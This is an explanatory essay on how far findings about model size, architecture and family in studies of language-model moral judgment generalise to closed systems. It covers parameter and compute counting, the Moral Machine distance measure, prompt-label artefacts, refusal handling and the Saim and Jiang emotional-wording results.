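# Generalising findings about architecture and scale in language models to closed-source systems

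## Size, architecture, family and access: what the comparison is between

Researchers often compare language models to find out which of their features shape a behaviour. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had seven models rate how acceptable various actions were, with and without an emotional word added, and found that the smaller models' ratings shifted more. They warned that their conclusions about scale and architecture are limited in scope because the study left out many closed systems.

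Most people encounter language models through closed products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose makers publish little about how they built them. Whether a finding about "smaller models" applies to such a product depends first on what the finding means. This can be unclear because "size" can refer to several quantities, and researchers often write "architecture" when they mean the company that made the model.

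### Parameters, tokens and compute

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers that a model learns in training. Size, without a further qualifier, means the number of parameters. To predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, the model turns the text so far into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions with its weights, and produces a probability for every possible token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI that used a collection of web pages containing about 16 billion words. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, split these into about 23 billion tokens.

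Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to shape its behaviour: instruction tuning on example requests and answers, training towards the answers that people prefer, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good outcomes) and safety training. The French developer Mistral AI has released both the pretrained and post-trained versions of one of its models. The company's *Mistral Large 3.0* has separate entries for the Base and Instruct models, both released on 2 December 2025, and its *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes the Instruct model as the post-trained version.

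Post-training can change a model's results considerably without changing its size. Mistral AI previewed the next model in the line, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and then gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model's score on a test of working in a computer terminal rose from 28% to 41% over that time. This is one benchmark, unrelated to morals, but a study that compared the preview with the release would have found a large difference between two models of the same size.

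Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token, Kaplan and colleagues give an approximation equivalent to C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. When the model makes a prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations per token. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, another 4N per token.

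Their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters. On their default schedule (250,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens) a run processes about 131 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (1.31 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations,

or roughly two weeks on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. D counts a token every time it passes through the model. The collection had only 23 billion tokens, so such a run goes over it nearly six times. By the same formula, a model with 3 billion parameters and half as many training tokens would cost exactly as much to train, which is why parameter count and compute can rank the same two models differently.

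### One model, several sizes

The distinction matters more for models that are not dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. All the weights have to be in memory, but each token uses only its chosen experts and the parts of the model that every token passes through. The active parameter count is therefore much smaller than the total.

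Mistral Large 4 is a current example of a model with published total and active parameter counts. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) gives a total of one trillion, and Gerke's *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor* puts the preview's active count at about 49 billion. After the company released the weights on 29 October, news.at's *Mistral Large 4* cited an active count of about 52 billion from the model card and reported that the model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, along with one shared expert. By either count, about a twentieth of the model's parameters are active for any one token.

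The gap between 49 and 52 billion may come from counting different components. For the predecessor, Large 3, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters. The company's own model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, gives 673 and 39 billion for the language part alone and lists a 2.5-billion-parameter image component separately. Rounding adds further differences. The active count of the smaller Mistral Small 4 is 6 billion in Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* and 6.5 billion in NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026). These differences are harmless, since no conclusion should depend on a 5% difference in parameter count.

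For a mixture-of-experts model, the N in 6ND should be the number of active parameters, not the total, because active parameters set the amount of arithmetic per token. The table uses active parameters for the three Mistral models and for three models from Saim and Jiang's study, whose names include their parameter counts ("A3B" means about 3 billion active).

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training operations per token (billions) |
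| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1,000 | about 52 | 312 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 41 | 246 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 6.5 | 39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 70 | 420 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 18 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 | 8 | 48 |

Large 4 has fourteen times as many total parameters as Llama-3.3-70B, a dense model from Meta, but Llama has more active parameters and uses more compute per token. The same reversal occurs between the emotion study's two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The one labelled 30B has nearly four times the total parameters of the 8B model but fewer than half the active ones. Anyone who cites this pair as evidence that larger models are steadier is measuring size by total parameters, perhaps without noticing. Either measure can be defended, since all the weights store what the model has learned but only the active ones are used for a given token.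 The choice therefore needs an argument, and studies of moral judgment that simply sort models by the number in their names do not give one.

Even among dense models, the rule for counting weights can change a result. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the weights that turn each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Embeddings are a small share of a large model, but in one of their smallest, with two layers and a width of 128, they come to about 6.4 million weights and everything else to about 0.4 million. Counting embeddings as part of the size made performance seem to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on size. When the researchers left them out, models of different depths fell onto a single line, apart from those with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions.

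Another common but looser substitution is between capability and size. Saim and Jiang write in their abstract that susceptibility falls with "model capability", and in their conclusion that smaller models are more susceptible than larger ones. Capability is measured by performance on tests, and developers can raise it with better data or more post-training without adding parameters, so the two claims need different evidence.

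### Architecture and family

Architecture, in the strict sense, is the structure of the network. It includes the number and width of the layers, whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts, and how the network connects tokens. It can connect them through attention, which lets the computation for each token draw directly on earlier ones, or through state-space layers, which carry a running summary forward. Architecture does not include the training data, the training methods or the identity of the developer.

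In practice, "architecture" often covers all of these. Saim and Jiang describe their seven models as spanning four "architectural families", and the models also carry four brand names, Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini. Each brand is a model family, a set of models that one developer released under one name. Members of a family usually share data, methods and some of their structure, though outsiders can seldom tell how much.

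Family and architecture can vary independently. The Mistral 3 generation contains three dense models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the mixture-of-experts model Large 3, with 675 billion, so comparing the smallest with the largest changes both size and architecture. The two Qwen models above also differ in both. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B belong to different families but have much the same architecture: both are dense Transformers, the attention-based design behind most current language models. If those two judge a moral case differently, the training data and post-training are more likely explanations than the structure of the network. A difference between families is still worth reporting, as long as readers don't take it for a difference between architectures.

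### Grades of access

How well researchers can separate these factors depends on what the developer has released. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Researchers can then look up the text the model was trained on and check when a behaviour appeared during training.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights and the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain the full probability distribution over next tokens. The model's size and architecture are therefore public, but its training data may remain secret. For example, NVIDIA's card for Mistral Small 4 states the architecture and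 both parameter counts but lists the collection of the training data as "Undisclosed". Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* also gives Mistral a score of 0 on disclosing which data from its own users went into training. A comparison of open-weight models can thus use exact parameter counts without establishing whether the larger model was also trained on different text.

A closed system takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Under Michaelov and colleagues' definition, the hidden procedure may contain one or more language models, along with steps before and after them. They argue that changing versions, uncertain attribution and withheld information each limit what a researcher can infer from the output. The provider usually does not disclose the size, architecture or training data either.

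The size of a closed model is usually unknown, but not always. For three weeks in October 2026, Mistral Large 4 was available only as a preview through the company's interface, although the press had already reported its parameter counts. Researchers who tested it then knew the size of a model they could not inspect. They also could not have checked their results later just by downloading the weights, because the October release had been through extra reinforcement learning. Access therefore depends on the version of a model and when it is tested.

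### Why people expect size to matter

The idea that size predicts performance owes much to Kaplan and colleagues. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (embeddings excluded) and measured the prediction loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that really came next. With enough data, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

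where N_c is a constant. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered little by comparison: a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports controlled runs in which one group trained all the models on text from one collection and varied one factor at a time. The paper uses "scale" to cover parameters, data and compute, and it reports diminishing returns when only parameters or only data grew. By its fit, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Developers who follow such advice produce large models that have also seen more text, so a later comparison of the finished models cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

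The law also describes prediction loss and contains no term for moral judgment. The models used in its experiments were text predictors that had not been post-trained into products. Lower loss may well go along with steadier moral ratings, but that needs separate evidence. The largest model in those experiments was less than a fifth the size of the smallest that Saim and Jiang tested.

### Size claims, architecture claims and transfer claims

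When a study reports that larger models do better on some moral test, readers can take away at least three different claims.

A size claim states that larger models do more or less of something. The weak form describes only the models tested, for example that among these seven, the smaller models' ratings shifted more. The strong form is the causal claim that a model's ratings would shift less if a developer made it larger and changed nothing else. Michaelov and colleagues similarly distinguish comparisons of what models do from studies that attribute a behaviour to some feature of the model, and they count scaling-law research among the latter. The weak form requires only reliable measurements and an agreed definition of size. The strong form also requires ruling out confounders, which are factors such as data and post-training that vary with size and also affect the behaviour.

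An architecture claim is a claim that a model's design causes a behaviour, for example that routing tokens to a few experts makes a model more sensitive to emotional wording. Evidence for it has to come from models that differ in design but are otherwise as similar as possible. A difference in behaviour between Llama and Qwen is poor evidence for it, even when their parameter counts match.

A transfer claim extends a conclusion about the models studied to a system outside that set, in particular a closed one. It can fail even if the other two claims are true. If greater size does make models steadier, that yields no prediction about a closed product of unknown size until somebody estimates its size, and even then the provider's post-training may have made the product more or less steady. A transfer claim can also succeed for reasons unrelated to size. A closed system might shift very little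 under emotional wording because its developer trained it to, in which case a researcher who had predicted this from its supposed size would have been right by luck.

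## Measuring moral judgment in open and closed models

To show that larger models judge more like humans, researchers need a score for each model, which they can get in several ways. Saim and Jiang asked their models for ratings from 1 to 7. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, had 75 models make life-and-death choices about a self-driving car and calculated how far each model's choices were from the human average. Both kinds of score can depend on how well a model follows instructions and how firmly it answers, both of which may change with size.

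### From a forced choice to a distance

Takemoto's measure comes from the Moral Machine, a website where Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the visitor decides which of two groups dies. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, rewrote the scenarios as text and gave each of four models up to 50,000 of them.

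The scenarios vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car stays on course or swerves. The model is prompted to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and replies without a clear choice are excluded from the analysis.

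The accompanying dataset, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), stores each choice as two rows, one for each group. In its example, either four passengers or five pedestrians will die. The choice spares the passengers, so their row has a 1 in the "Saved" column and the pedestrians' row has a 0.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a factor is the average change in a group's chance of being spared when the factor switches from one level to the other. If a model spares humans in 79% of scenarios that set humans against pets, the effect for species is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58. An effect of 1 means the factor always decides the outcome, 0 means it makes no difference, and a negative number means the model favours the other level.

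Each model ends up with nine effects, m₁ to m₉, and the human data supply nine more, h₁ to h₉. The AMCE distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

With only three factors, a human average of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and a model at (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) would give

D = √[(−0.3)² + 0.2² + 0²] = √0.13 ≈ 0.36.

This model gives the first factor too little weight and the second too much. The distance adds the two errors together, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

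### What random answers would score

A model that answers at random provides a useful reference point. Its effects are all close to zero, so its distance from the human list is about the length of that list as a vector. In the three-factor example, that is √(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²), or about 0.65.

The human effects in the Moral Machine data are approximately 0.58 for sparing humans over pets, 0.51 for more characters over fewer, 0.49 for the young over the old, 0.35 for lawful over unlawful pedestrians, 0.35 for higher over lower status, 0.16 for the fit, 0.12 for females, 0.10 for pedestrians over passengers and 0.06 for staying on course. Their squares add up to about 1.14. Random answers have expected effects of zero, so their distance from the human average is the square root of that sum, a little over 1.06. Takemoto takes his human values from the same experiment, so this should be the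 chance level for his distances too. Sampling noise would hardly change it, because with 10,000 scenarios each of the six character effects would typically differ from zero by only 0.02 or 0.03.

Some small models appear to do worse than chance. The coefficients of Takemoto's 2026 trend give a distance of about 1.4 for a model with one billion parameters, if size is entered in billions, as in his tables. Such a model might have unusual moral preferences, but there is a more mundane explanation.

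Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, examined the program that generated Takemoto's 2023 scenarios and found that it had spread the factors unevenly between the two labels. Choosing "Case 1" spared the pets in 6,278 scenarios and the humans in only 2,039. It also favoured the old over the young, men over women and passengers over pedestrians. A model that ignored the text and always answered "Case 1" would therefore get a species effect of

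(2,039 − 6,278) / 8,317 ≈ −0.51,

as if it valued pets above people. The same arithmetic for the other factors puts this model more than 2 away from the human average, about twice as far as a model answering at random. If the scenarios were balanced, its effects would all be near zero and it would score about 1.06.

Oh and Demberg found label habits this strong in two post-trained versions of OLMo, a fully open model, even after rebalancing the scenarios. One answered "Case 2" 99% of the time and the other 96%, and many of their effects were close to zero. Llama-3.1-70B split its answers much more evenly, 46% to 53%. In his 2026 paper, Takemoto refers readers to his 2023 paper for how he generated the scenarios and doesn't mention rebalancing them, so the same artefact may have inflated the distances he reported for the smaller models.

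Larger models could therefore improve from 1.4 to 1.06 without any human-like preferences, just by no longer favouring one label. Below 1.06, the answers must have something in common with human ones, but part of the improvement may still come from reading the scenarios correctly.

A model can also give valid answers while misreading the scenario. In the 2023 study, Google's PaLM 2 picked a case almost every time, but its choices were the furthest from humans' among the four models. It leaned slightly towards saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often replied that fewer people would die, which was false. This looks more like a failure to keep track of the two cases than a moral preference for saving fewer people.

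### Agreement and firmness

AMCE distance also mixes the direction of a preference with its strength. Suppose the human average is again (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and a model scores (1.0, 0.8, 0.2). The model's preferences have the same direction as the human ones on every factor but are twice as strong, and its distance is 0.65, the same as for random answers. If the model answered half the scenarios at random, its effects would halve and the distance would fall to zero.

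In a 2023 study, GPT-4 showed stronger preferences than humans on several factors, including species, number and legality. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, to make models less certain on Moral Machine scenarios. The models' agreement with human preferences improved significantly, although the researchers had not enlarged them or trained them on moral questions.

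A different measure can reverse the effect of firmness. In *MoralBench*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models to agree or disagree with moral statements that people had rated from 0 to 5. A model scores the average human rating if it agrees, and 5 minus that rating if it disagrees. For a statement with an average of 2.73, agreeing earns 2.73 points and disagreeing earns 2.27. A model therefore scores highest by taking the more popular side every time, however narrow the margin. If larger models lean the human way more firmly, their MoralBench scores could rise while their AMCE distance grows, and the two measures would support opposite conclusions about size.

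### Output probabilities and generated text

With an open-weight model, researchers can feed in a scenario and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "Case 1" and "Case 2" as the next words, without generating an answer. Most closed systems return only text, so researchers have to ask for a verdict and interpret the reply.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. For example, a model might assign 6% probability to "Case 1", 4% to "Case 2" and 90% to the opening words of a refusal. Comparing the two options would show a 60:40 lean towards the first, while scoring its text output would class most answers as invalid.

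Text-generation settings also matter, especially temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely answer. Suppose a model favours the humans 60:40 in every species scenario. At a temperature of 1, its answers keep those odds, and the AMCE is 0.20. At 0.6, the temperature Oh and Demberg used, the odds sharpen to about 66:34 and the AMCE rises to 0.33. At 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so the AMCE is 1. Takemoto ran his models at their default settings, which may differ between providers.

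Asking for an explicit verdict may also favour some models over others. Michaelov and colleagues illustrate this with grammar. The most reliable test of whether a model can produce grammatical text is whether it gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. Asking the model which of the two sentences is correct also tests how well it answers questions about language.

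In an early comparison, Hu and Levy (2023) tested the same models by asking explicit questions and by measuring the underlying probabilities. The answers often departed from the probabilities and were generally a worse measure of what the models had learned about language. Citing this and later work, Michaelov and colleagues argue that the question format helps larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, and so may make closed systems look better than they are.

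This evidence concerns language, but the same thing could happen with moral judgment. A small model might assign a higher probability to a story in which the driver spares the child, yet fail to answer with the right case number. Takemoto (2026) partly addressed this by preferring instruction-tuned models to base models, which often give unreliable replies to conversational prompts. But the models he kept differ in how much post-training they have had, and his measure cannot separate better moral judgment from better question answering.

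### Probabilities from repeated answers

Researchers can recover some of the missing information by asking a closed system the same thing many times. Scherrer, Shi, Feder and Blei (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, with 28 open and closed models and 1,367 scenarios that each offered two actions. For each scenario, they asked the model to choose A or B, to repeat the action it would take, and to say whether it preferred one action to the other. They asked each question with the actions in both orders, so every scenario had six forms.

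The researchers sampled several replies to each form of the question, matched each reply to an action where they could, and used the share of replies choosing an action as an estimate of its probability. They then averaged over the forms. A model that always answers "A" scores 50% on the A-or-B questions, because each action is labelled "A" half the time. The researchers also measured consistency between forms, which distinguishes this kind of model from one whose replies are split between the actions however the question is worded.

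In the 687 scenarios with a clear answer, most models chose the commonsense action. A few seemed uncertain only because their replies changed with the wording of the question. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but some had clear preferences, and the closed models tended to agree with one another. The method works on any system that returns text, though precise estimates take many queries. With 30 independent replies, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

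### Refusals and wording

Refusals can remove a model from a size comparison. In Takemoto's 2023 study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave valid answers to about 95% of the scenarios, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 80%. The 13-billion version gave almost no valid answers, and Takemoto left it out. He suggested differences in training data, architecture or complexity as possible reasons. The study therefore has no AMCE distance for the 13-billion version, and the distance for the 7-billion version covers only the scenarios to which it gave valid answers.

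It isn't obvious how a study should score a refusal. Oh and Demberg consider "I cannot choose between the two cases" a good response in principle, but it provides no choice to use in estimating an AMCE. Counting refusals as even splits would pull a model's effects towards zero. In one variant of their prompt, they discouraged refusals with the instruction "Never ever start your response with 'I'", which changes the task to get an answer.

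Small changes in wording also had large effects. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed when Oh and Demberg altered the original "Case 1"/"Case 2" prompt without changing its meaning, so a robust model would score 0.

| Change to the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Labels swapped, scenarios in the same order | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
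| Labels in the same order, scenarios swapped | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Request for a one-word answer put as a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |

Llama-3.1-70B is the steadiest in two of the rows, but swapping the labels still changed more than a third of its answers. Mistral-7B's answers changed little when the labels were swapped but a great deal when the scenarios were, as one would expect if it mostly chose by position. Testing only the label swap would have made it look robust. With Llama 2, switching to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of the measured preferences, so the wording alone could decide whether the model seemed to favour the old or the young.

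More recent models may be less fragile. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five frontier models ten pairs of moral scenarios that differed only in phrasing. Each model reached the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs. Ten pairs is a small sample, though, and rephrasing a scenario is a different test from swapping its labels.

### Instant and thinking modes

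Many current systems have a thinking mode, in which the model produces intermediate reasoning before it answers. Madur's main experiment tested whether this changes moral verdicts when the weights stay the same. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each answered 100 scenarios three times in each mode, which gave 2,963 usable replies in total. Madur then compared the majority verdicts.

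Few verdicts changed: 1% for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Overall agreement between the models also barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

In instant mode, the models disagreed on 21 of the scenarios. Thinking raised alpha on these from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so thinking may not have raised agreement at all. Madur also selected these scenarios for their disagreement in instant mode, and cases chosen this way often show less disagreement when measured again. Thinking produced a dissenter in four of the other 79 scenarios, on which the models had been unanimous.

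Thinking had a clearer effect on whether models judged different people consistently. Madur varied details such as nationality, religion or occupation in ten sets of three scenarios. With thinking on, the number of sets with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. It stayed at one each for Claude and Gemini. Changes of one or two sets are too small to support a general claim about thinking and fairness.

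The reasoning modes were hard to match across models. Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per reply and Qwen averaged 2,639, while Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed minimal reasoning. A difference between two closed products can therefore reflect how much each one reasoned before answering, and a comparison by size leaves this out if it doesn't report the mode.

### Familiar dilemmas

Famous moral dilemmas are probably in the training data of all these systems. Madur makes this point about his own trolley problems, which textbooks, blogs and earlier studies have discussed at length. All five models approved of diverting a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but they may simply have learned the usual answer.

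Takemoto argues that memorising outcomes cannot explain his trend, because combining nine factors produces far too many scenarios for the training data to contain them word for word. This addresses verbatim copying, but a model could also have learned the Moral Machine's results from a summary. The main findings, that people tend to spare humans over pets, the many over the few and the young over the old, fit in one sentence, and a model that had learned them could apply them to any new case. If larger models memorise more of their training data, their answers would be closer to the human average even if their moral judgment were no better.

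## Comparing model sizes within one family

Differences in training data can look like effects of size. Researchers can remove some of these differences by comparing models from the same family, which usually share much of their data and methods. A gap between an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 70-billion-parameter Llama therefore has fewer possible explanations than a gap between a small Llama and a large model from another company.

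Even within one family, differences between models may not come from parameter count alone. Since C ≈ 6ND for a dense model, a developer who raises the parameter count N must either train on fewer tokens D or use more compute C. Meta kept D roughly fixed for Llama 3.1. *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* lists more than 15 trillion training tokens for each of the family's three sizes, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 37 for the largest, which took about fifty times as much compute. A developer who kept compute constant would train larger models on fewer tokens, and might see a different trend across sizes.

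Besides size, models in a family can differ in release version, post-training and architecture, and the developer may have trained the small ones to imitate the large ones. Saim and Jiang's study of emotional wording includes two within-family pairs, and most of these differences occur in at least one of them.

### Emotional wording and moral ratings

Saim and Jiang drew on two datasets. From Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday moral situations, they took 4,678 on which the dataset records no broad agreement. All of these came from a Reddit forum where people describe what they did and ask strangers to judge it. From the Justice part of the ETHICS benchmark, they took 1,008 claims about what someone deserves. These come in groups of four almost identical sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, a woman feels justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner.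 Her claim is reasonable when the reason is that it is their anniversary, and unreasonable when the reason is that she cheated on him.

For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion from a list of twelve and made two variants by adding each emotion with a short template that never explains it. For "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter", one variant says the narrator does this "feeling joy" and the other "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated the original and both variants from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The shift is the variant's rating minus the original's.

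The table gives the mean shift on the Social-Chem-101 situations, with the standard deviation (SD) across situations in brackets. The last column gives the flip rate on the Justice claims: the percentage of groups in which the emotion switched which claims, reasonable or unreasonable, had the higher average rating.

| Model | Shift, positive emotion (SD) | Shift, negative emotion (SD) | Flips, positive / negative (%) |
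| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 (1.56) | −0.52 (2.29) | 11 / 20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 (1.01) | −1.15 (1.64) | 18 / 19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 (1.37) | +0.12 (1.35) | 14 / 16 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 (1.44) | +0.15 (1.75) | 3 / 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 (1.08) | −0.45 (1.12) | 7 / 7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 (1.09) | −0.17 (1.10) | 3 / 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 (0.82) | −0.24 (0.79) | 4 / 3 |

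Positive emotions raised the average rating in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. Some individual emotions did the opposite. Remorse raised ratings, perhaps because it shows that the narrator admits the wrong, and relief tended to lower them. When Saim and Jiang left out these two emotions, the effect of negative emotions on Qwen-3-30B's ratings changed from +0.15 to −0.38.

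In both families, the larger model has the smaller mean shifts. But a mean near zero can also result from large shifts in opposite directions, and the standard deviations suggest that this happened with Qwen. The root-mean-square shift, √(mean² + SD²), measures the typical size of a shift regardless of direction. Under positive emotions it is 1.58 for both Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B, so the larger model's ratings moved as much as the smaller one's, but less consistently upwards. Under negative emotions it is 2.00 for the smaller model and 1.76 for the larger, a much smaller gap than the means suggest. The evidence that the larger model shifts less is stronger for Llama, where the root-mean-square shift falls from 1.81 to 1.18 under positive emotions and from 2.35 to 1.21 under negative ones.

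The Qwen result also depends on which situations are used. In situations where people broadly agree about the verdict, positive emotions raised the larger model's ratings more, by 1.13 points for Qwen-3-30B compared with 0.97 for Qwen-3-8B.

The flip rates seem to show a stronger advantage for larger models, but they also depend on how far apart a model rated the claims to begin with. A small shift in ratings can reverse a half-point gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims, but not a 4-point gap. On the Justice claims, positive emotions raised the two Qwen models' ratings by similar amounts (0.90 and 0.79), yet the smaller model flipped six times as often. A wider initial gap in the larger model would explain this even if both models were equally susceptible to emotion.

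### People, prompts and the closed models

Four people also rated 100 of the Social-Chem-101 situations in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four showed the pattern common among the models, with higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ratings for negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't shift their ratings systematically as the models do, and that this difference is an alignment gap. Four annotators are too few to show how people in general respond, especially since their average changes with negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85.

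Even if the human ratings are taken at face value, the steadiest models were not the most human-like. Under negative emotions, Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B came closest to the average human change of +0.25, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash moved slightly in the opposite direction.

The rating prompt may have produced some of the shifts. It contained instructions to consider how much acceptability changes when emotions are added and to compare each variant with the original. A model that follows instructions closely might change its rating because the prompt seems to imply that it should. The experiment also had no variant with a neutral addition, such as a day of the week, which would have shown how much adding any words at all changes the ratings.

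GPT-5.1 both wrote the variants and rated them, which could have biased its result in either direction. Its own phrasing might affect its ratings less than those of other models, or it might have picked the emotions that it rates as making the greatest moral difference. Repeating the experiment with variants written by a different model would help settle this.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash have the smallest mean shifts across both kinds of emotion combined, and they are the only two models whose sizes are undisclosed. They support the claim that larger models are steadier only if one assumes that they are large. This assumption is easy to overlook because the abstract uses "capability" to mean size, and GPT-5.1 is plainly more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model, so it seems to belong at the large end of the trend.

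Saim and Jiang name the need to test more closed systems as a gap in their study. Such tests would show whether steadiness is common among commercial products, but they would do little to test the claim about size, because the new systems' parameter counts would also be unknown.

### The Llama pair

Both model sizes are public in the two remaining pairs, which are each within one family. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B differ in version as well as size. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024) gives 23 July 2024 as the release date of Llama 3.1, and the 3.3 model followed on 6 December.

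The benchmark table in Meta's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* shows how much a new version can matter, because it includes 70-billion-parameter models from both the 3.1 and 3.3 releases. On a coding test, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within version 3.1 added 7.9 points, and going from 3.1 to 3.3 at 70 billion added another 7.9. Anyone who compared only Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.3-70B might attribute the whole 15.8-point gap to size. On a test of following instructions, size added 7.1 points and the new version added 4.6. On a broad knowledge test, size added 13 points and the new version added none.

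On the mathematics test, the model version mattered more than a further large increase in size. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 77.0, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion scored 73.8.

Meta reports about the same amount of pretraining text for version 3.3 as for 3.1, and both have a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from post-training, which could easily affect moral ratings too. None of these benchmarks measures susceptibility to emotional wording, so they don't show how much of the difference between the two Llamas is due to size. Testing the 70-billion-parameter model from version 3.1 could show this. If its ratings shifted about as little as those of Llama-3.3-70B, the change of version would be unlikely to explain the difference.

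### The Qwen pair

The two Qwen models have more in common in pretraining. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen Team, all models in the series trained on about 36 trillion tokens. But the two differ in architecture. Qwen3-8B is dense and has 36 layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts with 48 layers, and each layer's router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token.

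The two models probably differ in version as well. Saim and Jiang call the larger model "Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct", which matches an updated release, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. The original Qwen3 models could switch between thinking and answering directly, but the update only answers directly. In Qwen's own tests without thinking, the update scored 61.3 on a mathematics competition, compared with 21.6 for its predecessor of the same size. Its win rate on a test of open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4.1, was 69.0, up from 24.8.

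An update of this kind can affect scores more than doubling a model's size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Qwen's models for images and text, includes scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for three text-only Qwen3 models. Comparing these models separates the effect of size from that of version.

| Benchmark | Original 4B | Original 8B | Updated 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
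| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.0 | 63.4 | 69.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 41.7 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 9.5 | 15.5 | 43.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.4 |

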